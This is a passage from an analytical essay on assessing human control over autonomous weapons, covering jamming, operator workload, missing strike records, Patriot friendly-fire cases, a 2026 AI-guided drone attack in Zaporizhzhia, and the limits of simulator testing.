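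A drone that flies at 100 km/h and locks on from a kilometre away reaches its target in 36 seconds. If jamming covers the last 300 metres, which take 11 seconds to cross, the pilot has at most 25 seconds to change course, minus a signal delay that can reach two or three seconds. A long-range jammer could remove this time altogether. A single rating from 0 to 5 does not show these differences, so an assessor should instead state how many seconds remain for intervention with and without jamming.

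Reports from 2026 differ on how much human control remains. In June, Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026), in a Norwegian engineering magazine, reported that pilots still fly the drones by hand and neural networks steer the last stretch. In August, 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) reported that Ukrainian drones could finish their missions after jamming cut off the operator. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that Ukrainian units use the Bumblebee, a drone that can work with or without a pilot. These accounts are compatible if a person usually picks the target but cannot always call off the attack.

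Armies have a good reason to accept this. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that one or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine. Under Calvert and Mecacci's formula, the improvement would count as greater capacity. But success here means reaching the selected object or coming reasonably close to it. If the pilot selects a decoy or a civilian lorry, the software will also guide the drone to that more reliably, so the success rate doesn't measure tracking.

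Speed makes intervention difficult even when nobody jams the link. Hawley says there were less than ten seconds to decide about the Tornado, while the British inquiry says there was one minute. The two may have measured from different moments. Hawley mentions the figure while discussing ballistic missiles, but the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The British figure is probably more reliable because that inquiry had the witness statements. The disagreement shows how hard it would be to use reaction time as a metric in combat, whereas in the driving simulator George and colleagues knew exactly when the car swerved.

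A crew with a minute to spare could ask someone else for advice, but this battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The Defense Science Board describes a Patriot battery on the battlefield as potentially "very much alone". The cascade does not account for this isolation because it rates people and not the links between them. An officer at headquarters with an excellent understanding of the air picture would raise the score even if nobody could reach him. He may still satisfy the tracing condition, but an assessor should leave him out when considering who could have stopped the launch.

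The number of weapons per operator also matters. Suppose an operator supervises eight munitions and needs five seconds to check each one's target. If all eight dive within the same 20 seconds, she can check only four. Her ratings for understanding and responsibility stay the same, but nobody supervises the other four strikes. Assessors should therefore test operators with the largest number of weapons they may have to supervise at once. Van Diggelen and colleagues list large numbers of robots, lost links and high tempo as the main reasons armed forces want autonomy, so a rating for operational control is least reliable in the conditions for which armies buy such weapons.

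Fatigue and fear are harder to reproduce in a test. CSIS notes that drone pilots work under the threat of detection and counterattack. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence after a symbol on their screen indicated a missile coming straight at them. The drivers in the Delft simulator were in no danger, and the supervisors of the firefighting robot could answer questions during pauses in the fire. Researchers can keep participants awake all night in a military simulator, but they cannot ethically make them believe they are about to die. Researchers also do not know how much that fear would change simulator scores, or in which direction. It might make one operator more watchful and another more willing to accept whatever target the software proposes.

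### Outcomes without records

Calculating a success rate requires knowing which attacks succeeded. Suppose a unit carries out 100 strikes. Observers confirm that 60 hit the right target and 10 hit the wrong one, but nobody can check the other 30. Capacity is then between 0.6 and 0.9. Leaving out the unknown cases gives 0.86, which is too high if mistakes are more common in places that observers cannot reach.

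Logs have a similar bias. A munition that explodes as intended destroys the log stored on board, so the surviving logs come disproportionately from duds. Sending the log by radio before impact would help, but jamming can block the transmission, and an attacker may want the weapon to keep radio silence.

An attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows what investigators can recover from a drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station. Ukrainian officials and experts say that the drones, a group of about six, had cameras but no antennas and sent no radio signals. They found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, they say, so they could view its terrain images and the code showing which kinds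 of target it could recognise.

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that operators had sent the drone to a specific petrol station, where it chose its final target itself. The software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby.

Most of the technical evidence comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, but the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its product, but that does not establish what software they ran. Still, the lack of antennas and radio signals is good evidence that nobody was steering by remote control.

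If the Ukrainian account is correct, investigators with a working copy of the software could learn quite a lot about tracking by showing it a propane tank, a water tank and an empty yard, and recording what it attacked. They would learn much less about tracing from the computer. Somebody chose the petrol station, but the available evidence does not show who, whether they knew how badly the drone handled buildings, or whether they accepted responsibility for the result. It is also not clear that better steering would have saved anyone, since a drone that worked perfectly would have blown up propane tanks at a petrol station.

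According to The Insider, CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. The attack was unusually well documented because it happened in a Ukrainian-held city and some drones survived. Ukraine is testing its own self-targeting systems in Russian-annexed Crimea, and Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from those attacks. There may have been nobody in a position to report them, so an assessor should not record the lack of reports as zero bad outcomes.

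Data were incomplete even in the Patriot cases, where the batteries survived. The Defense Science Board concluded that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. The British inquiry into the Tornado took 12 months, and the Public Accounts Committee attributes part of the delay to the difficulty of getting American technical data in a format that British systems could read.

Armed forces can partly avoid the problem by making a record before launch. It could include the search area, the permitted types of target, the software version and the person who authorised the attack. The unit would still have this record after the munition exploded, preferably with a copy elsewhere in case the unit came under attack. The record would give an assessor a starting point for tracing, although it would not show what the munition did in its final seconds.

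### Exercises and simulators

Defenders of the metrics can reply that nobody has to measure control during a battle, because crews can train in simulators and exercises can include jamming, decoys and broken equipment. The Patriot cases lend this reply surprising support. Exercises had repeatedly shown that the identification system for friendly aircraft performed poorly, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it properly. Hawley reports that operational tests had also revealed the misclassification problem, but that this finding never reached operator training. The developers assumed that crews would compensate for the fault, and nobody tested whether they could.

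A staged silent failure, like the one in the driving simulator, could have tested that assumption before the war. An assessor could also have used the same results to improve an evaluation cascade, by asking crews whether they knew the software confused aircraft with missiles. The measurements were possible, and some already existed, but the people who needed the results did not get them or did not act on them.

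Exercises would also provide evidence of how far skills decay when automation leaves them unused. The task counts only identify which skills those are. According to an army briefing quoted in GovExec's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". The quoted passage gives no measurements, but regular testing of those skills could have detected the decline.

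One military exercise that examined human control was the army's later test of PDB-6, new Patriot software that was supposed to correct many of the faults from 2003. The army also added a fire coordination centre to give the people making firing decisions a better picture of the airspace. One unit trained for the test from autumn 2005 to summer 2006, and Hawley's team evaluated the human side.

The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives. During the test, crews still shot down friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to such mistakes remained far too common. Hawley gives neither the number of crews nor the number of shootdowns, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. The test is also hard to interpret because the new centre may not have worked well, or the poorly trained crews may not have known how to use it.

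The test nevertheless shows how two of the metrics could mislead. An assessor who based a task count on completed training would have credited these crews with skills they lacked, a problem revealed only by watching them perform. Questionnaires would not have corrected the mistake, because operators unfamiliar with a system often "don't know what they don't know", as Hawley puts it.

Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO worked with military users to envision how soldiers and robots could carry out a search and rescue task together. This kind of exercise helps designers divide up the work, but it does not measure control. No military study appears to have published tracking or tracing scores for a stated number of operators, so the Delft experiments with drivers and with supervisors of the firefighting robot remain the closest quantitative evidence.

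The TNO researchers distinguish *prior control*, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from *real-time control*, which they exercise while it is happening. Somebody who programs a naval mine to explode at the sound of a particular ship exercises prior control. An assessor can ask her in advance which other ships sound similar and what would happen if one came past. Prior control allows more time to think but relies on older information, so van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making decisions early where possible and keeping the ability to adjust them later. Exercises can test the early decisions fairly realistically but are less informative about the late adjustments, which depend on communication links, time and composure under stress.

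Failure in an exercise is stronger evidence about combat performance than success. A crew that cannot spot a friendly aircraft in a quiet simulator is unlikely to do better under fire, but a crew that succeeds has shown only that it can handle the problems the exercise designers thought of. The Defense Science Board, quoted by Hawley, therefore recommended that training include "unbriefed surprises". Jamming is easier to stage than surprise. CSIS reports that the American company Shield AI flew its reconnaissance drone against seven jammers at a Ukrainian test range before using it over contested territory.

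Rare errors are hard to measure even in a perfectly realistic simulator. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit for its error rate is roughly 3/n. After 300 trials without a mistake, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 410 mistakes in 41,000 flights. To show that the rate was below one in 41,000, a tester would need about 123,000 trials without a mistake, which is possible only in software simulations without human crews.

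### What can still be scored before deployment

| Metric | What an assessor can score beforehand | What combat may make unmeasurable |
|---|---|---|
| Task count | Which required skills crews still have | Which of them crews can use when exhausted or under fire |
| Cascade: operational control | Seconds available to intervene, with jamming and with several weapons | How long the operator had in a particular attack |
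| Cascade: understanding | Answers to questions about known faults | Whether those answers still hold after the enemy adapts |
| Cascade: responsibility | Who has which duty, and whether they accept it | How responsible they felt at the moment of the attack |
| Tracking test | Error rates for specified targets and decoys | Error rates for decoys nobody has seen before |
| Capacity | Success rate in the exercise | Success rate when nobody can verify the outcome |
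| FeAR | Restriction of others' options in a scene with agreed norms | Any score at all when there is no agreed expected move |

Operators' training and their understanding of the system need separate tests. CSIS reports that people can learn to operate drones with autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. That may be long enough to learn to lock on to a target, but a short course could easily leave out the conditions in which the software confuses a civilian vehicle with a military one. Quizzing operators on such faults would take only a few minutes.

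Assigned responsibility is the easiest of these to establish beforehand, because an army can write down who has to approve a target and who has to report a fault. Somebody still has to connect these people. One operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, told CSIS that he receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission but does not know the analysts who write it. Before launch, an assessor could interview the operator and the analysts and check whether the plan mentions the drone's known weaknesses. If the plan omits them, the analysts' knowledge should not count towards the operator's rating.

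All these scores need an expiry date, because a tracking result applies only to one version of the software and one set of decoys, and a rating for understanding applies only to what people knew about that version. A unit that updates its drones every few weeks would have to repeat at least a short test after each update. When there is no time for that, the commander should know which version was last scored and what has changed since.
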